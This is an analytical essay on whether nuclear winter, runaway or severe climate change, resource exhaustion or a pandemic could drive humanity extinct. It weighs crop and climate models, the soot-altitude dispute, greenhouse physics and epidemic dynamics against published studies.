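The bigger threat to people far from the bombs is smoke. If a city contains enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sends up a tall column of hot air carrying soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. It also rises further because sunlight heats the particles, which warm the air around them. The soot spreads over both hemispheres and blocks some sunlight, which cools the ground.

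Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, absorbed sunlight, climbed higher and circled the world for months. But those fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot. The smallest war that Xia's team modelled puts up 5 million tonnes, at least 250 times as much. The fires therefore confirm that soot can rise in this way, but they don't show that burning cities would send up that much.

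In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that nuclear winter made a first strike suicidal, and the weapons physicist Edward Teller accused him of propaganda. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Teller did not directly dispute the cooling but insisted that too much was uncertain. After the Cold War ended, most scientists turned to other things. Bostrom and Garden both wrote during this lull, which helps explain why Bostrom could say only that the climatic effects were "not well known".

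Work resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers and their colleagues used modern climate models to study a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty 15-kiloton bombs. They found a cooling that lasted for years. It was milder than in the old simulations of a superpower war, but it lasted longer because those simulations had not properly represented smoke rising into the stratosphere.

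A war between the United States and Russia might put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Joshua Coupe, who simulated such a war, told the earth-science magazine Eos that global temperature would fall to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. By comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler than now at the coldest point of the last ice age. In the simulation, sunlight at the surface also falls by about 75%, and rain and snow by about 58%.

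### From lost sunlight to famine

Xia and colleagues fed simulated weather from the six wars into a model of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and another of ocean fisheries. They then worked out how much food each country would have in the second year, assuming that stored food had run out by then, that international trade in food had stopped, and that people ate half the grain now fed to livestock. They assumed that each country gave as many people as it could 1,911 kilocalories each a day and gave nothing to the rest, whom they counted as starving. The table uses the population of 2010, which was 6.7 billion in the countries covered. The last column is that population minus those without food.

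| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed by the bombs | Without food after two years | Still fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
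| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in their review *Extinction of the human species*, quote the headline results as more than 2 billion deaths for a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion for one between the United States and Russia. The first figure requires at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, and the fifth row uses more weapons than India and Pakistan are thought to own. Even in that war, more than four billion people would still have food. Bostrom's judgement that a war between the two countries would not be an existential risk therefore stands, although he mentioned only the danger to the cities under attack.

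The largest war leaves food for about 1.4 billion people, more than were alive in 1800, but they would not be spread evenly. In the second year, the food supply falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, by 84% in Pakistan and by 65% in India, which starts out warmer. Harvests in the crop model keep falling until the third or fourth year, when they are about 90% below normal. A tenth of the food available in 2010 would keep roughly a billion people alive on the same ration, if it reached them.

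The famine depends on trade as much as on the weather. If trade stopped and harvests stayed normal, about 5% of people, or some 350 million, would go without food, because many countries rely on imports. The figure in the table's first row is lower only because it assumes that people eat some of the animals' grain. The small war's famine therefore results mostly from the assumption that trade stops. Even the harvests in the 47-million-tonne war could feed everyone if the world shared them equally, wasted nothing and ate all the crops it now gives to animals. That is unlikely, but it means that the number of deaths, from none to 2.5 billion, depends on what people do with the food.

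Trade is quite likely to collapse after a nuclear war. Governments restricted rice exports during the price crisis of 2007 and 2008 even without such a war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper published in October 2026, warns that even a limited war could bring down linked systems of food, water, power and finance far from the explosions.

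The crop calculations leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground once smoke had damaged the ozone layer, all of which would make the famine worse. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of the smallest and largest wars to estimate the added sunburn and skin cancer. These harms are serious, but skin cancer is too slow and too rare to kill an entire population. The calculations also assume that farmers don't switch to hardier crops or move their fields and that people don't eat new foods, which makes the results too pessimistic.

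### Whether the soot would rise high enough

All these figures assume that the soot rises too high for rain to wash it out. Reisner and colleagues (2018), a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that most of it would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they took the war of a hundred 15-kiloton bombs and simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, instead of assuming a quantity of soot in the upper air. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly as much as the usual 5 million. But the great majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, so it soon left the atmosphere. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

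They also simulated putting 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the air between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and got much the same cooling as earlier researchers had. The two groups therefore roughly agree about what soot does at that height. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, attributes their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

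Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of fire, one that burned in something more like a suburb than a dense city, in too much wind and for only 40 minutes. The simulated fire also burned in dry air. When moist air rises in a column of smoke, its water condenses and gives off heat, which pushes the smoke higher. But condensing water also makes rain, which washes out soot, so adding moisture to the simulation could either increase or decrease the amount of soot that reaches high altitudes.

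A third team, Wagman and colleagues (2020), found conditions under which each side would be right. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* varied how much material burned per square centimetre of ground. With 1 gram, the soot soon came down and did not affect global climate. With 16 grams and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. It affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations, which would mean a shorter famine.

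The answer therefore depends mainly on how much there is to burn in the cities that would be hit. Past fires are a doubtful guide, because builders now use different materials and follow stricter fire rules. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the burnable material in American buildings, which should narrow the range of estimates for an attack on the United States, but Karachi and Delhi would need to be mapped separately.

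Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike has shaped their judgement. That may be so, but it doesn't establish how high the smoke would rise, and Ross grants that both camps have political commitments. Florian Jehn, who studies global catastrophes, criticises both sides more usefully in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos code and data to check the results. The studies that find severe cooling come from a small number of researchers, and many of them reuse the same simulations.

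Congress asked for an independent assessment, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) only partly provides one. Its committee reviewed the research but ran no models and did not estimate how cold it would get or how many people would die. The committee judged that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how cities burn and how people would behave, and that the uncertainties add up from one step to the next. It called for several teams to simulate the same war scenarios with different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

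The largest war the committee suggested studying has 2,000 warheads, because the committee assumed that countries would fire about half their stockpiles and keep the rest in reserve. The estimate of 5 billion deaths assumes more than twice as many warheads. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes instead of 150 million. The true figure could be lower, since the committee wanted scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The worst case in the table may therefore be worse than any war that military planners consider likely.

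Scientists have begun some of this comparison. The Exeter team used a British climate model to simulate a war on the Ukraine–Russia border and found years of severe disruption, and others have tested small amounts of soot in a Canadian model. Using more climate models will test how the atmosphere responds to soot, but finding out how much soot reaches it will require better fire research.

The United Nations has also set up a panel of 21 scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war, from the first days to the decades after. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, and the United Nations describes the study as the first of its kind since 1988. One member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*, so the panel will hear from both camps.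 Its deputy chair, Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings, seems to have made up his mind already. He said in Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* that he hopes to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", a conclusion that none of the famine calculations above supports.

### Food without sunlight

People could eat foods that need little sunlight. Jehn wrote his survey for the UN panel with help from ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed everyone after a global disaster. He lists seaweed, greenhouses, crops moved to warmer regions, and protein from single-celled organisms grown in tanks. Others have proposed mushrooms, insects and sugar made from plant fibre. One team screened red maple leaves for poisons to see whether a concentrate made from them would be safe to eat.

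Jehn thinks nothing in physics or present technology would stop humanity from growing enough food in a nuclear winter. He cites one model in which continued trade and fast, large-scale adaptation prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. The research is encouraging but mostly theoretical, and ALLFED did much of it itself. Nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. ALLFED and researchers at Pennsylvania State University are now growing plants under these conditions in closed chambers, but have not finished.

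Industry is a bigger obstacle. A protein factory needs steel, power and spare parts, and the countries that make most of these would be among the targets. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets for the 150-million-tonne war and lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. Jehn cites an estimate that losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from cold. Billions of people could therefore starve despite the new foods. But to prevent extinction, the foods would only have to work for the few million people in the best-placed countries, some of whom might not need them.

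### Where people would hold out

Australia is the best-placed large country in the crop model. Once trade stops, wheat provides almost half of its calories, and its wheat harvest rises, or falls only slightly, because the cooler weather suits the crop. New Zealand also does better than most countries. Both are surrounded by ocean, which cools slowly, and are far from the likely targets.

Xia's team expected refugees from Asia to reach Australia and New Zealand, but the two countries' troubles would come mainly from isolation, because they import much of their fuel and medicine. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* therefore plans New Zealand's harvests on the assumption that all trade has ended, even with Australia. It also leaves out the milk powder and frozen meat waiting for export, because these stocks would last only a short time. New Zealand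 normally exports so much food that it could have a very bad harvest before its own people starved.

To cause extinction, a war would have to kill these people too, or leave them unable to raise children. Nuclear winter in the models eases after about a decade, so the islanders would not have to endure it indefinitely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. For example, survivors would have no factories to make vaccines against a new disease.

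Toon is more pessimistic. He thinks famine and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". If the explosions killed hundreds of millions, that would mean several billion deaths, and the dispute about extinction is over whether everyone else would die too. He also points to the asteroid of 66 million years ago, which caused similar but more extreme changes and wiped out about 75% of known species. Unlike the dinosaurs, however, humans can store grain, fish from boats and burn coal to keep warm.

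A much longer winter would be more dangerous. Most simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, so they cannot rule out longer-lasting changes. The National Academies raise the possibility that spreading snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to sustain ice-age conditions after the soot had gone. People survived the last ice age with stone tools, but there were far fewer of them and they had skills that most Australians today lack.

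### Fewer warheads, but no treaty

In 2000 Discover counted almost 19,000 active American and Russian warheads. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give 2023 totals of 5,244 for the United States and 5,889 for Russia, or 11,133 together, and about 12,500 for the whole world. These totals include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, so the number ready for use has fallen by more than the 41% difference between the two counts. At the peak in the 1980s there were over 70,000 warheads.

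The limits on these weapons have weakened even as their numbers have fallen. The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Under the treaty, the two countries together had about 3,100 such warheads ready to use, fewer than the 4,400 assumed in the worst case of the famine calculations. Either country can now legally load stored warheads onto its existing missiles, which would make a war of that size possible again within a few years.

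Bostrom warned in 2002 that new arms races might produce bigger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and noted that the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained. Arsenals have so far stayed smaller than their Cold War peak, but Ross reports that essentially every nuclear state is now modernising or expanding its own. The next American land-based missile is meant to stay in service until about 2075.

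### How likely a war is, and how likely it is to kill everyone

Estimates of the chance of nuclear war are few and rough. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance over the 70 years the Guardian asked about is 1 − 0.99^70, or about 50%.

History is little help in choosing between Garden's view and this one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war had been 1% since then, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been 46%, so it is unsurprising that none has happened. At 3% a year, the chance would have been about 10%, which is low but not implausible. The selection effect that weakens other arguments from survival matters less here, because a nuclear war would probably leave people alive to record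 it.

The chance that such a war would kill everyone is even less certain, and no model has produced an estimate. If one all-out war in a thousand did so, a 1% annual risk of war, or 63% over a century, would mean a risk of extinction of about 0.06% per century. That is about 75 times the risk of being hit by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give as 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. If only one war in a million killed everyone, the asteroid risk would be higher. Bostrom's high ranking of nuclear war therefore depends on the chance that such a war would kill everyone, which neither he nor anyone since has been able to estimate.

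Historians can improve estimates of the chance of nuclear war by studying false alarms and crises, although they still have to judge how close each one came to war. To improve estimates of the chance that a war would kill everyone, scientists need to measure what is in cities and how it burns, test how crops grow in dim light, run climate models for longer than 20 years, and find out whether an island cut off from trade could keep its farms going. Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would reduce the danger even before this research is done, because fewer burning cities would make less soot, whichever side is right about how high it rises.

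## Whether climate change or exhausted resources could end humanity

Environmental ruin led the Physics Forums poll of 2005. Warming was in the news when people voted. Five months earlier, Resilience's *Climate change* (2005) had reported that a task force of politicians, business leaders and academics thought the world might pass a "point of no return" within ten years. But runaway global warming came last among Bostrom's eleven sudden disasters, and he put moderate warming and threats to biodiversity among the disasters humanity could survive. He left species loss, air pollution and a gradual fall in fertility off the list because he thought they were too unlikely to end humanity.

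Nick Brooks, a climate researcher at the University of East Anglia, took a similar view when Ravilious interviewed him in 2005. He expected at least 2°C of warming by 2100 and feared food shortages, mass migration and the collapse of whole societies. He did not expect extinction, though he said climate change "certainly has the potential to devastate". The Guardian gave warming a danger score of 6 out of 10. It rated the chance of more than 2°C of warming within 70 years, not the chance of extinction, as "high", which a commentator at openDemocracy took to mean 61% to 85%.

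Between 2000 and 2005, people described three ways a damaged environment might end humanity. The Earth might become like Venus, the living world and human fertility might both fail, or food might run out.

### How a runaway greenhouse works

Discover's list of 2000 explained the Venus scenario as a feedback in which warmth evaporates water and the vapour traps more heat, which evaporates more water. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, call this explanation a common misconception. Water vapour does amplify warming today, but a hotter surface also sends more heat to space, so the temperature settles at a new level.

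For warming to run away, there has to be a limit on how much heat the planet can send to space. It would happen like this:

1. Stronger sunlight heats the ocean until water vapour makes up much of the air.
2. The vapour absorbs all the heat that rises from the surface, so only the upper air radiates to space.
3. The temperature of that upper layer now depends on how water condenses, and no longer on how hot the ground is. The heat escaping to space therefore levels off, at about 300 watts per square metre.
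4. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps warming until the whole ocean has evaporated. It stops at around 1,100°C, when the surface glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Adding carbon dioxide warms the surface but doesn't raise how much heat has to escape, so on this theory it cannot push the planet over the limit. A darker Earth might cross the limit by absorbing more sunlight, but Goldblatt and Watson calculate that it would have to absorb another 45 watts per square metre. Turning all land into ocean would add 5, and removing every low cloud would add 25.

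Venus gets nearly twice as much sunlight as the Earth. According to *Lessons from Venus* (Benestad and Pierrehumbert, 2006), Venus probably lost its ocean early, when sunlight broke up water vapour high in the atmosphere and the hydrogen escaped. Without water, carbon dioxide from volcanoes could no longer turn into limestone, so it built up in the air. The Earth has about as much carbon dioxide, but nearly all of it is in rock. The thick atmosphere of Venus is therefore largely a result of its runaway greenhouse effect, which makes it a poor guide to what burning coal would do on Earth.

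### Whether people could start one

The climate scientist James Hansen once thought climate change could end humanity. *Will Earth's Ocean Boil Away?* (Kunzig, 2013) quotes him as writing that if people burned all the oil, gas and coal, and then the tar sands as well, the "Venus syndrome", a runaway greenhouse effect, would be "a dead certainty". He and his colleagues later withdrew from that position, finding in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) that no plausible human emissions could cause a true runaway.

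They also noted that people use the word for much milder changes that human emissions could conceivably set off, such as warming that melts ice sheets and releases methane. Leslie mixed the two meanings in 2002 when he described dying vegetation and methane escaping from tundra and the seabed, then quoted the scientist James Lovelock's worst case, an Earth nearly as hot as boiling water. The feedbacks Leslie listed are real, but nobody has shown that they could heat the Earth that much.

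Goldblatt soon had to correct his own paper. "I was plain wrong," he told Kunzig. New calculations showed that water vapour absorbs more radiation than he had assumed, which lowers the limit on how much heat can escape and raises the amount of sunlight absorbed. A runaway greenhouse effect was possible in theory, but it would take about 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, 75 times the level in 2013 and about ten times what people could reach by burning all the fossil fuels. His model left out clouds, which on balance cool the Earth today.

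Models that simulate the whole atmosphere in three dimensions give more reassuring results, partly because they include the dry air near the tropics, through which heat escapes. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, a 2013 paper, puts the threshold at about 375 watts of arriving sunlight per square metre, compared with about 340 now. Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, got the same figure for an Earth with 376 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 400 watts for one with none. Carbon dioxide therefore lowers the threshold, though they were not trying to find the threshold's exact value.

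The Sun would have to be about 10% brighter to reach 375 watts. Goldblatt expects a runaway greenhouse effect in half a billion to a billion years. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) cites simulations in which the Earth does not start losing its oceans for at least 1.5 billion years.

A few researchers still disagree. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) argues that runaway warming remains possible if rising temperatures release carbon from unstable natural stores. By Goldblatt's figure, those stores would have to release about nine times as much carbon as burning all the world's fossil fuels would.

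Raymond Pierrehumbert reassured Kunzig that the ocean survived 56 million years ago, when a natural surge of carbon dioxide made the Earth much hotter. The selection effect that weakens other arguments from survival also weakens this one, so the case against a runaway greenhouse effect rests mainly on physics.

A less extreme state, the *moist greenhouse*, would be easier to reach. Water vapour gets into the upper atmosphere, and the ocean escapes into space over geological time. The heat would threaten people long before the loss of water did. In older calculations, reaching this state took more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) mentions studies in which about 6,000 is enough, at an average temperature of 27 to 29°C, or 11 to 13°C warmer than today. Even 6,000 is about twice the concentration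 that Goldblatt's figures imply for burning all fossil fuels. Goldblatt and Watson would not rule it out, because nobody knows how clouds would behave in such a climate. Better cloud models would do the most to settle the question.

### Dying species and falling fertility

Powell and Martindale wrote in Discover that human activity was destroying at least 30,000 species a year, and that the loss of one species can have effects far away. On Isle Royale in Lake Superior, snowy winters make wolves hunt in larger packs. The wolves kill more moose, so more young fir trees survive and take carbon dioxide out of the air. A collapse might come from a similar link that nobody had noticed.

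That is a good reason to protect species, but it does not explain how everyone would die. The magazine's most specific example was the loss of pollinating insects. Without these insects, people would lose many fruits, nuts and vegetables and would eat worse, but most grain would still grow. Wheat, rice and maize, which supply much of the world's food, do not need insects to pollinate them.

Leslie imagined a broader version, in which poisons built up, fertilisers killed rivers and seas, and the ozone layer wore away. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, and the layer is slowly recovering.

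Falling fertility could in principle cause extinction without killing anybody, but it would be slow. If pollution, or anything else, cut births everywhere to one child per woman, each generation would be half the size of the last. Eight billion people would take about 23 generations, or roughly 700 years, to dwindle to 1,000. That would leave time to find the cause or to rely on the people it affects least to have children. A chemical that made everyone sterile within a few years would leave far less time, but the disputed evidence about dioxins concerned reduced fertility.

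### The famine that oil shortages were supposed to bring

Forecasts of famine had a bad record by 2000. In the 1960s and 1970s many writers expected population to outgrow the food supply, as Malthus had. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, point out that these forecasts were wrong but still did harm by helping to persuade several governments to force people to have sterilisations and abortions. China's one-child policy led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions, they write.

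By 2004 and 2005 people worried more about oil. Farmers run their tractors on diesel, lorries and ships carry the harvest, and factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, so a fuel shortage could cause a food shortage. Many forecasters relied on the American geologist M. King Hubbert, who held that a region's oil output follows a bell-shaped curve and starts to fall once about half the oil has gone. In 1956 he used this rule to correctly predict that American output would peak around 1970. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist, applied it to the whole world and, partly as a joke, picked Thanksgiving Day 2005 for the peak. The most pessimistic writers expected billions to starve after the peak.

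World oil supply rose from about 77 million barrels a day in 2000 to about 103 million in 2024. American output passed its 1970 peak in 2018, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. Hubbert's curve had left out the effect of high prices, which made it profitable to extract oil that had previously been too expensive.

World crop output also rose by more than half between 2000 and 2022, according to United Nations figures, while population rose by about 30%. The world grew enough food for everyone, but roughly 670 million people were still undernourished in 2024, mostly because of poverty and conflict. Famines have become much smaller. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, while Somalia's famine of 2010 to 2012, among the worst of this century, killed about 260,000. Drought started the Somali famine, and an armed group made it far deadlier by keeping out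 aid.

The forecasters were right that farming depends on industry. Sri Lanka banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021, and Burgess and colleagues say the ban contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. But even an accurate forecast of famine would not have implied extinction. As people die, the population needs less food, so a famine tends to end while many are still alive. Famine could kill everyone only if harvests everywhere kept falling faster than the population until they reached zero.

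### Collapse through linked failures

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make the best recent case for worrying about climate change. They argue that warming could bring down societies through failures that set one another off, even if heat and hunger did not kill everyone directly. A poor harvest might lead governments to ban food exports, which would raise prices elsewhere, topple weak governments and start wars. They also think warming could help diseases spread.

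By their figures, the chance that the four main maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their output in any year is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. On a path of high emissions and high population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. One simulation suggests that rising carbon dioxide could break up the low clouds over the oceans and add another 8°C of warming.

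Losing a tenth of the maize is far less severe than the 90% fall in harvests in models of the largest nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues do not estimate the chance of extinction but call for research into it. The most plausible routes they describe are indirect, such as a nuclear war that warming helped to start. That makes the total risk from warming hard to calculate. If warming made such a war 50% more likely, it would also raise the risk of extinction from war by 50%, but a list of separate dangers would count the whole increase under war.

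Burgess and colleagues replied that disaster scenarios already get too much attention. The pathway behind the figure of two billion assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy, which they consider implausible. A more realistic pathway leads to 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, with economic losses of about 2% to 15%. Even in a pessimistic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that talk of an endgame would make people give up. That may be a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't change how large the danger is.

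In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argued that a catastrophe does not require extreme warming. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the climate's response, physical impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five do is 0.99^5, or about 95%, leaving a risk of about 5%.

The 99% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that failure in any one layer is enough. But high emissions would do less damage if the climate responded weakly, and a fragile society needs a shock before it collapses. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail independently, the same numbers would give a risk of 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. The actual risk lies somewhere between the two results and depends on how the layers affect one another, which Kemp and colleagues want people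 to study.

Recent projections are close to the middle of Burgess and colleagues' range. Eos reported in February 2026 that the world was on course for about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that carbon emissions rose by 1.1% in 2025. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), the paper Eos was covering, identifies sixteen parts of the climate system that might tip into a new state. Ten of them could speed up warming, and together they might hold the Earth at about 5°C above its pre-industrial temperature for a very long time. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist who was not involved in the study, told Eos that this was unlikely but plausible enough to worry about. Even 5°C is less than half the warming needed for the moist greenhouse.

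Bostrom had hoped that technology would counteract the warming in time. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might do so, but only for as long as it continued. Kemp and colleagues warn that if a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would return abruptly, when people were least able to cope with it.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

Climate change and exhausted resources may matter most after some other disaster. Bostrom questioned whether survivors could rebuild, partly because the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to extract might be gone.

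His worry is more convincing for fuel than for metal. Burning coal destroys it, but most of the iron and copper that people have mined is still in buildings, cars and cables, often in a purer form than any ore. A small population could use that scrap for generations. Replacing fuel would be harder but may be possible. Thick seams of coal still lie close to the surface in places such as Wyoming, rivers can drive mills and generators, and Brazilian ironworks still use charcoal. Nobody has ever had to build an industrial economy on charcoal and water power alone, so whether it can be done is unknown.

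A changed climate could make rebuilding even harder. Farming societies developed during the unusually stable climate of the past 12,000 years, and survivors might have to start again in a hotter and less predictable one. Kemp and colleagues call this a *latent risk*, a danger that does little harm until something else goes wrong.

Survivors who failed to rebuild would not necessarily die out soon. The natural risk of extinction is probably no higher than 1 in 87,000 a year, and even at that rate, people who never recovered would have a 50% chance of lasting another 60,000 years. A few scattered bands in a damaged world might do much worse. Their chances would depend on how many people survived the original disaster, and where.

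## Whether a disease could kill everyone

In April 2005 Maria Zambon, head of the influenza laboratory at Britain's Health Protection Agency, told the Guardian that another major pandemic was inevitable. She did not expect it to wipe out humanity, because a virus does not benefit from killing everyone it could infect. Ravilious, who interviewed her, rated the chance of a viral pandemic within 70 years as "very high" and its danger as 3 out of 10.

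A blog post published the same day, *Viral Pandemic* (2005), called Zambon's reasoning unsound. Many of the viruses most dangerous to people came from other species, such as birds, and a virus that can live in birds can survive without human hosts. Most mutations are also failures, so the fact that a virus would die out after killing all its hosts would not prevent it from killing them.

The argument could apply only to natural diseases, because a person can design a germ without regard to whether it survives. Bostrom had treated the two dangers separately in 2002, ranking engineered germs fifth and natural disease ninth among his sudden disasters.

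### Whether viruses grow milder

Zambon was drawing on the old idea that every parasite evolves towards harmlessness, since a dead host cannot pass it on. This was the conventional wisdom until the 1980s, according to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*. *Death is overrated* credits Roy Anderson and Robert May with changing biologists' minds. They pointed out that natural selection favours whichever strain spreads best, and that harming the host may be a side effect of spreading well.

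Suppose a mild strain infects one new person every four days and its victims recover after twelve, so each patient infects three others. A second strain copies itself faster, so it infects someone every two days, but it kills the patient after eight. Each patient infects four people. A third strain infects someone every day but kills after two days, so each patient infects only two. The second strain will take over, even though it kills everyone who catches it.

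Among Australian rabbits, somewhat milder strains of the myxomatosis virus largely replaced the almost always fatal original within a few years, but the most common of these strains still killed between 70% and 95% of ordinary rabbits. Other diseases have not grown milder. A virus that has probably lived among Pacific herring for several centuries still kills young fish in large numbers, according to *Annual Recurrences of Viral Hemorrhagic Septicemia Epizootics in Age 0 Pacific Herring*.

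Natural selection does little to make a virus milder if it kills its victims after they have stopped infecting others. People with COVID-19 are most infectious in the first days, and those who die usually do so weeks later. HIV can spread for years before it kills. The blog post concluded from this that AIDS might exterminate humanity within a century or so. The reasoning about slow diseases was sound, but the forecast was poor, since new HIV infections had already peaked in the 1990s and have since fallen by more than half.

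The reply to Zambon was right that evolution does not guarantee that a disease will leave survivors. Selection acts on how well a strain is spreading now, so a strain can keep spreading well until it runs out of hosts.

### Species that disease has wiped out

A better reason to expect some hosts to survive is that animals meet less often as their numbers fall. Below a certain density, each sick animal infects fewer than one other on average, and the disease dies out before the host does. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, explain this and list the ways it can fail. Another species may carry the disease and keep reinfecting the survivors. The disease may spread by sex or by insects, so that it depends less on how crowded the hosts are. Or the host may become so rare that chance events drive it extinct.

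All of these have happened to animals. One count attributed 31 of 833 known extinctions, about 4%, to infectious disease, and McCallum and colleagues suspect that biologists have missed others. The worst case is a skin fungus that the amphibian trade spread around the world from the Korean peninsula. It has wiped out more than 70 species and endangered about 500. The fungus survives in water and on frogs that tolerate it, so it can keep killing a vulnerable species even when only a few animals are left.

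The evidence for mammals is much thinner. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, found only one study good enough to name disease as the main cause of an extinction. It examined two rat species native to Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. Ships accidentally brought black rats carrying a parasite to the island in 1899, and by 1908 both native species seemed to have disappeared. In 2000, *Discover* had reported MacPhee's theory that a virulent disease killed off many large American mammals around 12,000 years ago. In 2013, he and Greenwood wrote that the possible cases in the fossil record lacked adequate corroboration.

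They thought a disease could end a species if another animal carried it without much harm, and if it readily infected every age group and killed half to three-quarters of the animals it infected. Even then, they expected extinction to take repeated outbreaks over several years, which would leave only 50 to 500 animals, few enough for chance events to eliminate.

Rabies meets part of this description without threatening the species. It kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, and dogs, foxes and bats keep it in circulation. But people hardly ever catch it from one another, so nearly every human case starts with an animal bite. To threaten everyone, a virus would have to keep circulating in some animal, spread easily between people, and remain deadly while doing both.

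### Getting from most people to all of them

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND points out that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only a thousand, it would have to kill all but one person in eight million.

It would also have to reach them. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people who never catch the disease, s, satisfies

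s = e^(−R(1 − s))

where R is the number of people whom each patient infects at the start. If R is 3, about 6% of people escape, or nearly 500 million. If R is 15, roughly as high as for measles, about 2,500 escape. The model assumes that everyone mixes freely and that nobody hides, so a real epidemic would miss more people than this. It also assumes that patients have fewer chances to infect others as people die, and survivors who crowded into the same few towns could spoil that.

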